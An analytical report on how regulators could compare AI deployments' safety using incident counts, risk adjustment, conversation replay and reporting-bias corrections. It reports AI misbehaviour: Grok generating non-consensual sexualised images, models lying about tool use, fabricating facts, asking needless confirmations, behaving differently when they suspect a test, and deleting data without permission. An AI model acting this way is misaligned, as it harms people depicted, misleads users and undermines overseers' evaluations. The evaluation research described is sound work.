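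Musk drew attention to the feature on 31 December by sharing a Grok image of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from that date, a fourteenfold rise. They conservatively estimate that at least 41% were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that the total included more than 23,000 sexualised images of children. On 8 January, X limited image creation to paying users, and the number of images fell significantly.

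The people at risk were often not the ones making the requests. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 of the images, requested by about 8,500 users between 25 December and 1 January, and found that 53% showed people in minimal attire. Among replies that called on Grok for any purpose, 97.5% came from someone other than the original poster. One could therefore have learned little about Grok's potential victims from a record of its users.

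A test by nine reporters suggests that xAI could not have blamed its users for Grok's sexualized images. Reuters' *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how they prompted Grok after X had announced new restrictions, sometimes stating that the person in the picture did not consent. Grok complied with 29 of the 43 prompts in the second round, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused identical or nearly identical ones. This was in effect a small replay with the requests held constant, so differences between users can't explain the different responses.

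These sources don't measure how many people turned to Grok because its safeguards were weak. The surge followed a new feature and publicity from the company's owner, and an online trend can also attract more people as it spreads. But the company or its owner chose the feature, the publicity, the filters and the later limit to paying users. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, argues that the safeguards were "removed, or never built" for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. Vergnolle also found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. The European Commission's investigation was still open in early December 2026.

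Ordinary risk adjustment could go badly wrong in such a case. Suppose that one service receives 95% of all requests to undress people and complies with two thirds of them, while its rivals refuse every one. The average compliance rate across the market is then 63%. If a regulator uses this average to calculate expected counts, the service's incident ratio for these requests is only 1.05. Estimating the risk within providers doesn't help, because that method assumes that a given type of request adds the same risk everywhere. The regulator would have to leave each service out of its own benchmark. This service's expected count would then be zero, and every image it produced would count as excess.

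### Two services with the same incident ratio

The smoothed null would probably flag a service as extreme as that one. Cases are harder when a service that attracts vulnerable people has the same incident ratio as one that treats them carelessly. For example, a crisis-support chatbot and a companion app could each have the same counts as deployment C, 400 incidents expected and 640 observed. Both would have a ratio of 1.6, and the smoothed null would flag both.

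The chatbot's users face twice their recorded risk, but its careful design prevents a fifth of the incidents they would have at an average service (400 × 2 × 0.8 = 640). The companion app advertises to lonely teenagers, whose risk is 25% higher than recorded, and its careless design raises incidents by another 28% (400 × 1.25 × 1.28 = 640).

If the analyst could record distress at first contact, the expected counts would be 800 for the chatbot and 500 for the app, giving ratios of 0.80 and 1.28. Moving all the chatbot's users to average services would then add 160 incidents, and moving all the app's users would prevent 140. The app's ratio of 1.28 is well below the limit of about 1.5 that applies when τ is 0.3, so the app would still be flagged only if the better adjustment also reduced τ to about 0.16 or less.

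Both providers chose to serve vulnerable people, so choice alone can't determine blame. People in crisis need help from somewhere, and the chatbot gives them safer help than they would get on average. Without the advertising, some of the teenagers might never have used a companion app, in which case their incidents wouldn't have happened. An analyst who compares the app only with what an average service would do for the same users misses this harm. To judge it, an authority has to decide whether the company should have sought those users.

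Suppose instead that the analyst measures distress after a month of use, when the app has already made its users lonelier. If their greater distress raises the expected count to 640, the app's ratio falls to 1.00 because the analyst has adjusted for harm the app caused.

The app's developer might also ask to be compared only with other companion apps. If most of them are equally careless, the app's ratio will again be close to 1. The crisis-support provider has a better case for a separate peer group, since a general assistant rarely faces the same situations. But an authority that agrees to this should also check how people in crisis do with other kinds of help, because crisis chatbots could all be unsafe in the same way.

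## Measuring case mix instead of absorbing it

An analyst can come close to testing several AI systems on the same users by having each system answer the same messages from recorded conversations and counting the incidents each one produces. Hospitals can't be compared this way, because nobody can send one hospital's patients through another to see whether they would have done better there. The replay holds the users fixed, including any unrecorded traits that show in what they wrote. The reporters who gave Grok's prompts to its rivals ran a very small replay of this kind.

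Deployments C and D from the earlier example show what a replay adds. C has average safety but serves many people in crisis, while D has poor filters and unusually low-risk users. Suppose each handled 2 million conversations, and an analyst replays both sets through both systems. The table gives invented incident rates per 100,000 conversations.

| | C's conversations | D's conversations |
|---|---|---|
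| C's system answers | 32 | 16 |
| D's system answers | 48 | 24 |

Ordinary incident counts contain only the 32 and the 24, which make C look a third worse than D. Adding the other two cells shows that D's system produces 50% more incidents than C's with either group of users, and that C's users have twice as many incidents as D's with either system. An empirical null would have treated both differences as ordinary variation and widened its limits to cover them.

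Risk adjustment on recorded features is an indirect way to estimate the same thing. Someone has to guess which features make a conversation dangerous, record them, and estimate how much risk each one adds. A replay skips those steps, but it needs the full text of the conversations and access to the competing systems. Once a provider has the features, using them takes much less work than a replay, so a regulator with hundreds of deployments to compare would probably want both methods.

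### Features that providers could record

Providers already infer a good deal about their users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes extra restrictions for users the company believes are under 18, so the company must predict age. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions stricter refusals for users flagged as potentially high risk, and a safeguard that combines safety signals from several conversations. A provider could use any of this information to calculate a deployment's expected number of incidents.

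| Feature | How a provider could get it | Cost to privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Topic, language and tools available | Software labels each conversation | Low, if the provider shares only totals |
| Age group | Prediction or an age check | The provider holds a personal fact, or a guess, about every user |
| Signs of crisis or attempted misuse | Signals combined across conversations | The provider has to link a person's conversations over time |
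| Health, income and isolation | Questions to users, or inference from their messages | High, and many people may refuse to answer |

A provider that is too quick to label users as in crisis will raise its own expected count, much as New York's hospitals reported far more heart failure once doing so counted in their favour. A regulator could guard against this by requiring every provider to run the same labelling software.

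The most private features may matter most. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Professionals in the two fields wrote profiles of imaginary clients, covering 14 factors and three levels of vulnerability. An automated judge rated each answer's safety from 1 to 7, once without the profile and once with it. For highly vulnerable clients, ratings of the same answers fell from about 5 ("safe") without the profile to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") with it.

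Kempermann and colleagues tested whether users could close the gap by revealing relevant facts themselves. They added up to five facts to the prompts, chosen either by what users said they would disclose or by what professionals considered most relevant. Neither choice fully closed the gap. The exact scores depend on the judge, which the study did not formally validate against human ratings, but the result is a problem for replay as well as for risk adjustment. A replay includes only what the user typed, so a grader who reads the transcript can miss that the advice was dangerous for that person.

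A cruder adjustment needs no personal data. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, propose multiplying a model's failure rate on each type of harmful request by how often people make such requests:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real use

An analyst could insert each deployment's own mix of requests and add up the results. This would account for a deployment that receives many requests about violence, but not for one whose requests about violence are unusually hard to recognise. The method also treats every answer that isn't a refusal as a failure.

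### OpenAI's replay of 1.3 million conversations

OpenAI ran the largest test of replay to forecast, before releasing a new model, how often it would misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They covered four successive releases, with about 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

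The researchers randomly sample user messages from conversations with the old model, delete everything after each sampled message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated grader, itself a version of GPT-5, then checks the reply for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as harassment or unsafe help with self-harm, and nine concern conduct, such as inventing the results of a tool. The share of replies marked in a category is the forecast for that category. After the release, the researchers run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecasts.

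OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between predicted and actual rates across 60 forecasts, 20 for each of three releases. This correlation is less useful for comparing providers than it sounds, because the actual rates ran from about one to several hundred per 100,000 replies, and a forecast that captured only which kinds of misbehaviour are common would also correlate strongly. The median error was 1.5-fold, so for a true rate of 10 the forecast might be 15 or 6.7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

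On a harder test, replay did not forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than assuming no change from GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by the probability it assigned to the counts that later occurred. Replay scored better than GPT-5.2's rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). The forecasts registered before the release had failed the same test (p = 0.64). An improved set, finalised after the release but before the team saw the outcomes, came closer (p = 0.20), but no longer did once the researchers corrected a copying error that had favoured replay.

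Some of the individual forecasts explain the mixed result. Rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, replay forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Using a browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

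Replay did well when the model's behaviour really changed. Its forecast was closer to the new rate than the old rate was in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least 1.5-fold, but in only three of the other nine. Lying about tools is the best example for profiling. GPT-5.4 had triple the old rate even when it answered GPT-5.2's users, so the increase probably came from the model rather than from a change in its users.

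A regulator who trusted the replay would have concluded that GPT-5.4 halved fabricated facts, when they rose by a fifth. The forecast for the calculator trick was wrong by a factor of 21.

Replay did predict changes better than OpenAI's usual test, a collection of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Among comparable categories that changed by at least 1.5-fold, replay predicted the direction of the change 12 times out of 13, and the difficult prompts seven times. Replayed conversations also look less like tests. When asked to pick out tests, GPT-5.2 chose about 5% of both real and replayed conversations, but nearly all the conventional tests. This matters to a regulator because a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

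### What the errors reveal about case mix

A forecast can be wrong because the replay is unrealistic or because the new model's users bring different conversations. Williams and colleagues measured the two effects separately for GPT-5.4. They had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' conversations again and compared the resulting rate with its actual rate to measure how realistic the replay was. They then compared those answers with GPT-5.4's replayed answers to GPT-5.2's users to measure the effect of the change in conversations.

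Most of the largest errors came from the replay environment, where, for example, tools behaved differently than in real use. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. That remaining error measures case mix directly, since the model and environment were the same and incident rates differed only because the conversations did.

A factor of 2.5 is much smaller than 21, but it is still large for flagging. In the earlier examples, the smoothed null's limit for a very large deployment was about 1.49, so a deployment of average safety whose users raised its rate 2.5-fold would be far above the limit. However, the 2.5 figure is the worst of 20 categories, and the difference does not come from users alone. The recorded conversations also include the old model's earlier replies, which may have steered users towards or away from trouble.

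The researchers also tracked the rates over time. The median variation within a single deployment was greater than the median variation between one deployment and the next, so for a typical category, the rate depended more on the weeks examined than on the model. Above the 75th percentile, the variation between deployments was greater, so the biggest changes tended to come with a new model.

These data can't establish that λ, the share of the variance between providers that they don't control, is high, because they come from one developer and one product. ChatGPT's users in November resemble its users in January far more than a companion app's users resemble a coding assistant's, so the study probably understates how much case mix varies between providers. But it probably understates differences in safety too, because successive GPT-5 models share much of their training and most of their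 safety policies. The true λ could therefore be higher or lower than any estimate from these figures.

Some of the variation within a deployment also comes from the developer's own decisions rather than case mix. OpenAI changed its system prompt, the standing instructions to the model, and made other adjustments between releases. The study suggests that a regulator shouldn't use a single λ for every kind of incident, because the model seems to matter most in some categories and the surrounding conditions in others. It also suggests estimating expected counts from conversations in the same weeks as the incidents.

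### Comparing developers from outside

A regulator without access to private logs could replay public conversations. WildChat is a collection of about a million conversations, gathered in 2023 and 2024 from people who got free use of ChatGPT in exchange for agreeing to publication. Williams and colleagues ran 100,000 of them through each of three GPT-5 models. The resulting forecasts were off by 2.44-fold on average, compared with 1.75-fold for forecasts from recent private data. They also used the results to pick the better of two models on a given misbehaviour, and were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

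More than a third of such verdicts would therefore be wrong, which is far too many for a public label. Models from different developers may differ more than successive GPT-5 models do, which would make the better one easier to pick. The study could not check this because it had real-world rates only for OpenAI's models.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four developers. This seems to be the broadest replay across developers so far. They compared the resulting ranking of the models with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios. The two rankings agreed on 53 of the 55 pairs among the 11 models they shared.

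The agreement is impressive, but both rankings come from tests, and neither measures how often the other developers' models cause incidents among their own users. Developers disagree about what content is permissible, so Sheahan and Carroll let the judge, GPT-5.4, decide what counted as misaligned. They acknowledge that it may have favoured OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3 barely changed the order, but OpenAI also makes o3, so a judge from a company with no model in the comparison would be more convincing.

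Sheahan and Carroll accessed the models through APIs, which don't necessarily include the consumer apps' filters and instructions. A fair comparison of deployments has to replay prompts through the whole system, because a provider may rely on a filter to make up for a weak model.

Public conversations can show which system is safer for WildChat's users, but not how difficult any particular deployment's users are. Calculating a deployment's expected count requires that deployment's own conversations.

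### Conversations that would have gone differently

Williams and colleagues replayed only one reply per conversation, and early experiments with longer replays did not noticeably improve their forecasts. Longer replays may still help with harms that build up slowly. Their forecast for replies that encourage emotional dependence was 10.6 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 32.1, although the gap may have had other causes.

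Replaying a late message can also excuse the provider, like adjusting for late distress. If a companion app has made a user desperate by turn 20, every system that takes over at turn 21 will have more incidents, so the app's expected count will rise. Starting each replay from the user's first message avoids this, except for users the app has already affected in earlier conversations. But someone then has to invent what the user would have said to the new system from the second message on.

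*CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how far models encourage users to become attached to them, shows how much this matters. It ran eight models through the same scenarios, with a simulated user who could escalate over up to 12 turns. Conversations with Anthropic's Haiku almost always ended early after repeated refusals, while those with Google's Gemini almost always ran through the full escalation. A transcript from either model would be a poor guide to what the same user would go on to say to the other.

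Simulated users can adapt, but they add noise. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) builds them from recorded coding sessions. When the coding agent took more initiative, the simulated users needed fewer messages in about half of the tasks, as one would expect of people who react to what they see. *FIGS* (2026), which tests whether models flatter users or give in to them, found that rerunning a scenario changed the verdict in about a quarter of cases. The changes largely cancelled out, and each model's overall failure rate stayed within 3 to 5 percentage points. A regulator should therefore compare rates over many replays rather than rely on single conversations.

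Agents that use tools are even harder to replay, because the replay could repeat real actions such as deleting files. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes feeding the new model the recorded tool results, which works until the new model takes an action the old one didn't. Williams and colleagues instead had a language model imitate the tools. When it had access to the original conversation and the code as it stood at the time, another model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the replay 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

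OpenAI has since used this method to compare two models on 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. OpenAI points out that rates from real usage would be confounded in ways that a matched comparison avoids. However, Astra's reasoning showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of the replays, while the rate in the original sessions, which came from several models, was 0.76%. On tasks where neither model showed such suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

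Public conversations are a poor substitute here. Sheahan and Carroll's forecasts from WildChat had errors about 37 times larger for six categories related to agents' work than for the other categories.

The grader can matter as much as the conversations. The two automated judges in *CoMPASS* ranked the conversations similarly, with correlations from 0.62 to 0.80, but one gave average scores 0.49 to 0.80 points higher than the other. If each provider graded its own incidents, a gap like that could look like a difference in safety, so replay helps only if the same grader scores every system's answers.

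Even the developers' own logs are incomplete. OpenAI's study left out people who don't allow the use of their data, as well as temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. People with the most sensitive problems may well be more likely to use temporary chats. OpenAI also doesn't expect to be able to measure harms that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

### Using replay in an empirical null

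The most direct use of a replay is to replace the expected count. For a deployment with N conversations,

E = N × (average incident rate of the other systems on this deployment's conversations)

The average leaves out the deployment's own system, as in the example based on Grok. Suppose the other systems on the market are on average as safe as C's. C's expected count is then 2 million × 32/100,000 = 640, which equals its observed count, so its Z-score drops from 12 to zero. D has 480 incidents against an expected 320, so its Z-score rises from 4 to 8.9.

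The new expected count has errors of its own, and the null has to allow for them. If u is the relative standard error of E, the variance of Z for a deployment of average safety is approximately

1 + E·(u² + λτ²)

Here τ² and λ refer to the new incident ratios. If the replay captured case mix completely, λ would be zero.

Chance alone makes u large when incidents are rare. Replaying 100,000 of D's conversations would produce about 16 incidents, so u would be 1/√16, or 0.25. With λ at zero, D's cut-off would be 7.5, and D would still get a flag. Reducing u to 0.05 would take about 400 incidents, or 2.5 million replays, which means sending D's conversations to more than one system.

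More replays do not remove errors in the replay environment. In its later work on GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports a median error of 1.2-fold between replayed and actual rates for the same model. If such errors are roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, their standard deviation is about 0.27. Added to the chance error from 100,000 replays, this would raise D's cut-off to 11.0, and D would not be flagged. With 2.5 million replays, the cut-off would be 8.3 and D would be flagged. For a very large deployment, the limit on the incident ratio would be about 1.44, hardly lower than the 1.49 it replaces. At that accuracy, the main benefit of replay is to correct the ratios, so that D is flagged and C isn't.

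The environment may be better than this suggests, because OpenAI considers most of the 1.2-fold error consistent with chance. Analysts can also remove some of this error by comparing replays with replays, as OpenAI now does for new models. An analyst would replay D's own system too and divide its rate of 24 by the others' rate of 16, which cancels faults that affect every system equally. The replay software should stay the same throughout, since OpenAI could not check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 after changing its own replay software.

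If a regulator can afford replays for only a sample of deployments, it can use them to estimate λ for the rest. It would first run one common set of conversations through every system in the sample. The variance of the resulting incident ratios, after subtracting chance, estimates σq², the variance due to safety. Running each deployment's conversations through one common system gives σc², the variance due to case mix. If the two are unrelated,

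λ = σc² / (σq² + σc²)

If, for illustration, the standard deviations are 0.15 for safety and 0.26 for case mix, then τ is 0.3 and λ is 0.75. Because the sample measures both safety and case mix in the same deployments, it also shows whether safer providers attract harder users, which incident counts can't show.

Setting λ is a much weaker correction than using a new expected count, because it gives every deployment of the same size the same allowance. With λ at 0.75, the cut-off for deployments with 400 expected incidents is 8.7, so C would still get a flag and D would not. The estimate also treats all case mix as beyond the provider's control. If some providers sought out vulnerable users, the authority would have to choose a lower λ, and it could not determine how much lower from any replay.

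Privacy may decide which of these methods is feasible. Running every rival system on D's conversations would send its users' words to its competitors. One alternative is a reference model with downloadable weights, which D could run on its own computers and which would produce only a count to report. The expected count would then be

E = κ × N × (the reference model's incident rate on this deployment's conversations)

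where the regulator chooses κ so that expected and observed incidents have the same total across the market. A reference model that is careless in general does no harm, because κ corrects for it. One that is careless only in Spanish would give Spanish-language services too generous an expected count, so the regulator would do better to average several models from different developers.

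## Whether incident counts measure harm

A replay can correct the number of incidents an analyst expects from a deployment, but the observed number has to be right too. In a replay, one grader checks every system's answers, whereas ordinary monitoring depends on someone noticing and reporting each harm. Providers differ in how hard they look and how much they disclose. The dialysis studies hardly faced this problem because they counted deaths, which a facility can't easily overlook, while a chatbot's bad advice may leave no trace outside the conversation.

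Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate an incident count into reporting, exposure and harm per use. If reporting is split into detection and disclosure, the rate that reaches a regulator is

reported rate = h × d × r / e

Here h is the true number of harms per unit of use, and d is the share of harms that the provider or anyone else detects. r is the share of detected harms that reach the regulator under the right provider's name, and e is the recorded exposure divided by the true exposure. If d, r and e are the same for every deployment, they change the observed count and the market average equally and cancel out of the incident ratio. Otherwise, the ratio reflects differences in detection, reporting and recorded exposure as well as harm.

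The next table compares three invented deployments that each handle 2 million conversations. The lax deployment also counts automated test messages as conversations, which doubles its recorded exposure.

| Deployment | True harms per 100,000 | Detected (d) | Reported if detected (r) | Exposure error (e) | Reported rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilant | 40 | 80% | 90% | 1 | 28.8 |
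| Typical | 60 | 50% | 70% | 1 | 21.0 |
| Lax | 90 | 30% | 40% | 2 | 5.4 |

The reported rates rank the deployments in the reverse order of actual harm. The vigilant deployment harms its users least, yet its reported rate is more than five times that of the lax one.

Collecting more reports would not reveal the mistake. If harms follow a Poisson distribution and each has the same independent chance of being reported, the reported count is also Poisson, with a lower mean. A deployment that averages 800 harms, each with a 50% chance of being reported, has the same distribution of reported counts as one that averages 400 harms, all of them reported.

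### What the calibration does with reporting differences

Suppose the average reported rate across the market is 20 per 100,000 and τ is 0.3, as in the earlier examples. The vigilant deployment then has 576 reported incidents against an expected 400, which gives a ratio of 1.44 and a Z-score of 8.8. The test against the average flags it, but the smoothed null does not, because its cut-off at this size is 10.0. Here the calibration prevents an unfair label.

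That protection has a limit. If the vigilant deployment improves its detection from 80% to 95%, its count rises to 684 and its Z-score to 14.2, so it gets a flag even though its users are no worse off. The lax deployment has 216 reported incidents against an expected 800. Its true harm rate could rise to about 500 per 100,000, more than 12 times the vigilant deployment's, before the smoothed null flagged it.

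Differences in reporting also widen the null for every deployment. Suppose true harm rates vary between deployments with a standard deviation of 0.3, relative to the average, and detection, reporting and exposure errors together add independent variation with a standard deviation of 0.4. The standard deviation of the incident ratios is about 0.5, and the limit for a very large deployment rises from 1.49 to 1.82. A very large deployment that harms its users 60% more often than average would be certain to get a flag if all providers reported alike, but with these differences in reporting it has only about a 36% chance. A deployment of average safety whose provider records twice the usual share of its harms has a ratio of 2.0 and gets a flag.

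The uncontrolled share, λ, can't correct for this, because it separates what providers control from what they don't, and providers control how carefully they look for harm. An authority that lowered λ for that reason would narrow the null and flag more of the providers that report diligently.

Providers that care about safety may well also report harms more carefully, which would make the counts even less informative. With the standard deviations above, and all the factors on a logarithmic scale, the correlation between reported and true harm rates is 0.6 if safety and reporting are unrelated. It falls to 0.28 if the correlation between a deployment's true harm rate and the share of harms it captures is −0.5, and to zero if that correlation is −0.75. If that correlation is even more negative, deployments with higher reported rates are safer on average.

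The calibration works better when differences in reporting depend on provider size. If large providers report more because they have bigger monitoring teams, the mean of the smoothed null rises with size, so each provider is compared with others that have similar teams.

Publishing the flags could make reporting worse. The vigilant deployment's operator could bring its rate down to the market average by reporting 62.5% of the harms it detects instead of 90%. That would take much less effort than preventing harm, and no user would benefit.

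### Hospitals that report more

English hospitals are a good test of whether incident reports can be used to compare institutions. Since 2003, a national system has collected staff reports of events that harmed or could have harmed patients, and the hospital regulator has used the rates to assess safety. In *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) compared the 2011 reporting rates of 148 hospital trusts with other measures of quality.

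The rates had no visible relation to the official mortality ratio (rank correlation −0.01), and chance could easily explain their correlation with patients' ratings of their care (0.09). The rates were somewhat higher at trusts where staff felt encouraged to report (0.26) and lower where staff believed the trust punished people involved in incidents (−0.18). They rose slightly with the share of staff who said they had reported an incident in the past month (0.18), but had no clear relation to the share who had seen one (0.09).

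These correlations are weak and leave most of the differences between trusts unexplained. The mortality ratio is also a poor measure of avoidable harm, and a better measure might have shown some connection. Reports of deaths had a borderline correlation of 0.16 with the mortality ratio, which suggests that counts of outcomes too serious to ignore are a little more informative. Howell and colleagues concluded that regulators should not judge a hospital's safety by its reporting rate.

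These rates had no visible relation to mortality, yet they would far exceed the usual guideline of 0.7 for inter-unit reliability. The median was 5.87 reports per 100 admissions, and the middle half of the trusts spanned a range of 2.06. If the rates were normally distributed, their standard deviation would be about 26% of the median. The trusts averaged 2,700 reports each, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 2% of the median. The inter-unit reliability is therefore about 0.99.

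The reports were also very incomplete. An earlier review of case notes, cited by Howell and colleagues, found that the system captured only 5% of the errors that harmed patients. A US government report put the figure for adverse events among Medicare patients at 14%. When capture is this low, a small difference in capture can greatly change a hospital's reported rate. A hospital that captures 6% of its harms will have a reported rate 50% higher than an equally safe one that captures 4%.

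### Hospitals that look more

Detection alone can change a hospital's results, as it does with blood clots after surgery. Doctors find many of these clots only if they order a scan. In *Evaluation of surveillance bias* (2013), Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues examined 954,926 Medicare patients discharged from 2,786 American hospitals after major operations. The researchers divided the hospitals into four groups by how often each scanned patients for clots, and compared the groups' risk-adjusted clot rates.

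| Per 1,000 patients | Quarter of hospitals that scanned least | Quarter that scanned most |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 32 | 167 |
| Clots, after risk adjustment | 5.0 | 13.5 |

The hospitals that scanned most found about 8 clots per 100 scans, compared with about 16 at those that scanned least, as one would expect if the hospitals that scanned most were also scanning lower-risk patients. Some hospitals may still scan more because their patients have more clots.

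Hospitals with more accreditations and other signs of quality gave the recommended treatment to prevent clots slightly more often, to 95.5% of patients compared with 93.3%. Yet their clot rate was a third higher, at 6.4 per 1,000 compared with 4.8, probably because they looked harder for clots.

Critics objected that these results came from billing records. Ju, Chung and colleagues (2014), in *Association between hospital imaging use and venous thromboembolism events rates*, therefore repeated the comparison at 208 hospitals with clinically recorded outcomes and more detailed risk adjustment. The clot rate was still 1.7 times as high in the quarter of hospitals that scanned most (1.92%) as in the quarter that scanned least (1.13%). The ratio in the billing records was 2.7, so better data may have removed part of the bias, though the two studies did not cover the same hospitals. No other hospital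 characteristic was significantly associated with the clot rate.

Clot counts also depend on when a hospital checks for clots. The official American clot indicator is meant to exclude clots that patients already had on admission, but it relies on the hospital to record them as such. Surti, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *The role of early venous duplex screening*, studied surgical patients at a large Los Angeles hospital who were scanned within 48 hours of admission. Among the 196 whom the indicator counted as having developed a clot during their stay, 20.9% already had an acute deep clot on the early scan. Doctors chose whom to scan, so the share may differ elsewhere.

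The same problems would arise with AI. A provider that runs a classifier over every conversation will find more harm than one that waits for complaints. Checking for distress at first contact, rather than only after a complaint, also lets a provider show that some crises began before its chatbot was involved.

### Incidents that reach the news

The public databases of AI incidents rely mostly on news reports. Mengesha and colleagues used two of them, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, in a case study of chatbots and self-harm. Some American users seek support from chatbots for suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and they asked in how many of these conversations the chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them.

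The exposure estimate starts from OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It applies this share to the estimated number of Americans using any chatbot each week, which grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. The harm estimate uses OpenAI's tests of its models on difficult conversations about self-harm. It puts the share of undesirable responses at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and 8% from October.

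| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Harms counted in those entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| Separate cases in the OECD monitor | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful share of those conversations | 60% | 33% |

Every count of harm rose, while the estimated rate per conversation fell by almost half. Mengesha and colleagues classified the trend as "mitigating", meaning that use is growing but each use is becoming safer. After allowing for errors of up to twofold in the harm estimates and 1.5-fold in exposure, they gave a weight of 59% to this classification, 10% to the alternative that each use was becoming more dangerous, and the rest to "unclassifiable".

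The estimates are rough. OpenAI ran its tests on especially difficult conversations, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones. The growth in exposure comes entirely from growth in users, because the calculation holds the 0.15% constant. The calculation also applies OpenAI's rates to every company, so it can't show whether one chatbot is safer than another.

Two entries account for nearly all the increase in harms counted in the AI Incident Database. One describes an assessment of chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote self-harm and other dangers. The other is based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, so OpenAI's disclosure raised the count. As of May 2026, Google had not published such a figure for Gemini, the second most used chatbot, and so avoided a similar entry.

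Mengesha and colleagues have a good reason to compare years rather than companies. If the share of harms that people detect and report stays the same from year to year, it cancels out of the trend, but it doesn't cancel out of a comparison between companies that monitor their users differently. A regulator could therefore compare a deployment with its own past more reliably than with other companies' deployments, as long as the deployment's monitoring hasn't changed.

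For driverless cars, researchers can check news reports directly against mandatory ones. California requires companies that test these cars to report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AI Incident Database for 2019 to early 2025. The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.12. Allowing for reporting delays raised it to at most 0.20, which was still not statistically significant.

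They also used each source to assign every month to one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two sources agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is therefore

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

Part of this disagreement was inevitable because the news database had no incidents in 54% of the months, which put those months in a phase that never applied to the mandatory reports. In the other months, the phases from the two sources matched about a third of the time, compared with about a fifth expected by chance. That is slightly better than chance but far too weak to support a label. The study compared months, not companies, so it is only indirect evidence of how well news reports would identify the more dangerous company.

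Reporting delays can also distort a comparison. Driverless-car incidents were reported after an average delay of 170 days. A recently launched deployment could look safer than an older one merely because reports about it had not yet arrived.

The MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* lists the developer as unknown for almost half of all reported incidents. Among incidents that involve the ten most frequently reported developers, OpenAI accounts for 14% and Meta for 10%. These shares aren't adjusted for how much people use each company's systems or how easily people recognise them. If two developers each had 200 incidents, and people identified the first developer in 70% of its cases and the second in 30%, the tracker would list 140 incidents for the first and 60 for the second.

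### Choosing what to count as use

Exposure errors can be as large as errors in the incident count. In hiring, Santoro reports an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, but nobody knows how many individual decisions AI shapes. Employers don't have to disclose it, and vendors don't report their volumes. If two vendors had the same number of customers but one handled ten times as many applications, a rate per customer would make the busier one look ten times as dangerous.

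Even an accurate figure can give the wrong comparison if it measures the wrong thing. Suppose a companion app has 100 incidents in 100,000 conversations averaging 200 messages, and an office assistant has 200 incidents in a million conversations averaging 10 messages. The companion app's incident rate is five times the office assistant's per conversation, but a quarter of it per message.

| | Companion app | Office assistant |
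|---|---|---|
| Incidents per 100,000 conversations | 100 | 20 |
| Incidents per million messages | 5 | 20 |

The app looks five times as dangerous per conversation but a quarter as dangerous per message, and neither figure is simply wrong. Many of the publicised suicides in the self-harm case study followed thousands of messages, so a rate per user may be better for harms that build up over weeks. Because every provider will prefer the measure that favours it, a regulator has to choose one for each type of harm before seeing the results.

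### What companies have to report

The European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in hiring or policing, to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) consultation notice lists the aims as detecting risks early, ensuring accountability, enabling quick action and building public trust, and does not list comparing providers as an aim.

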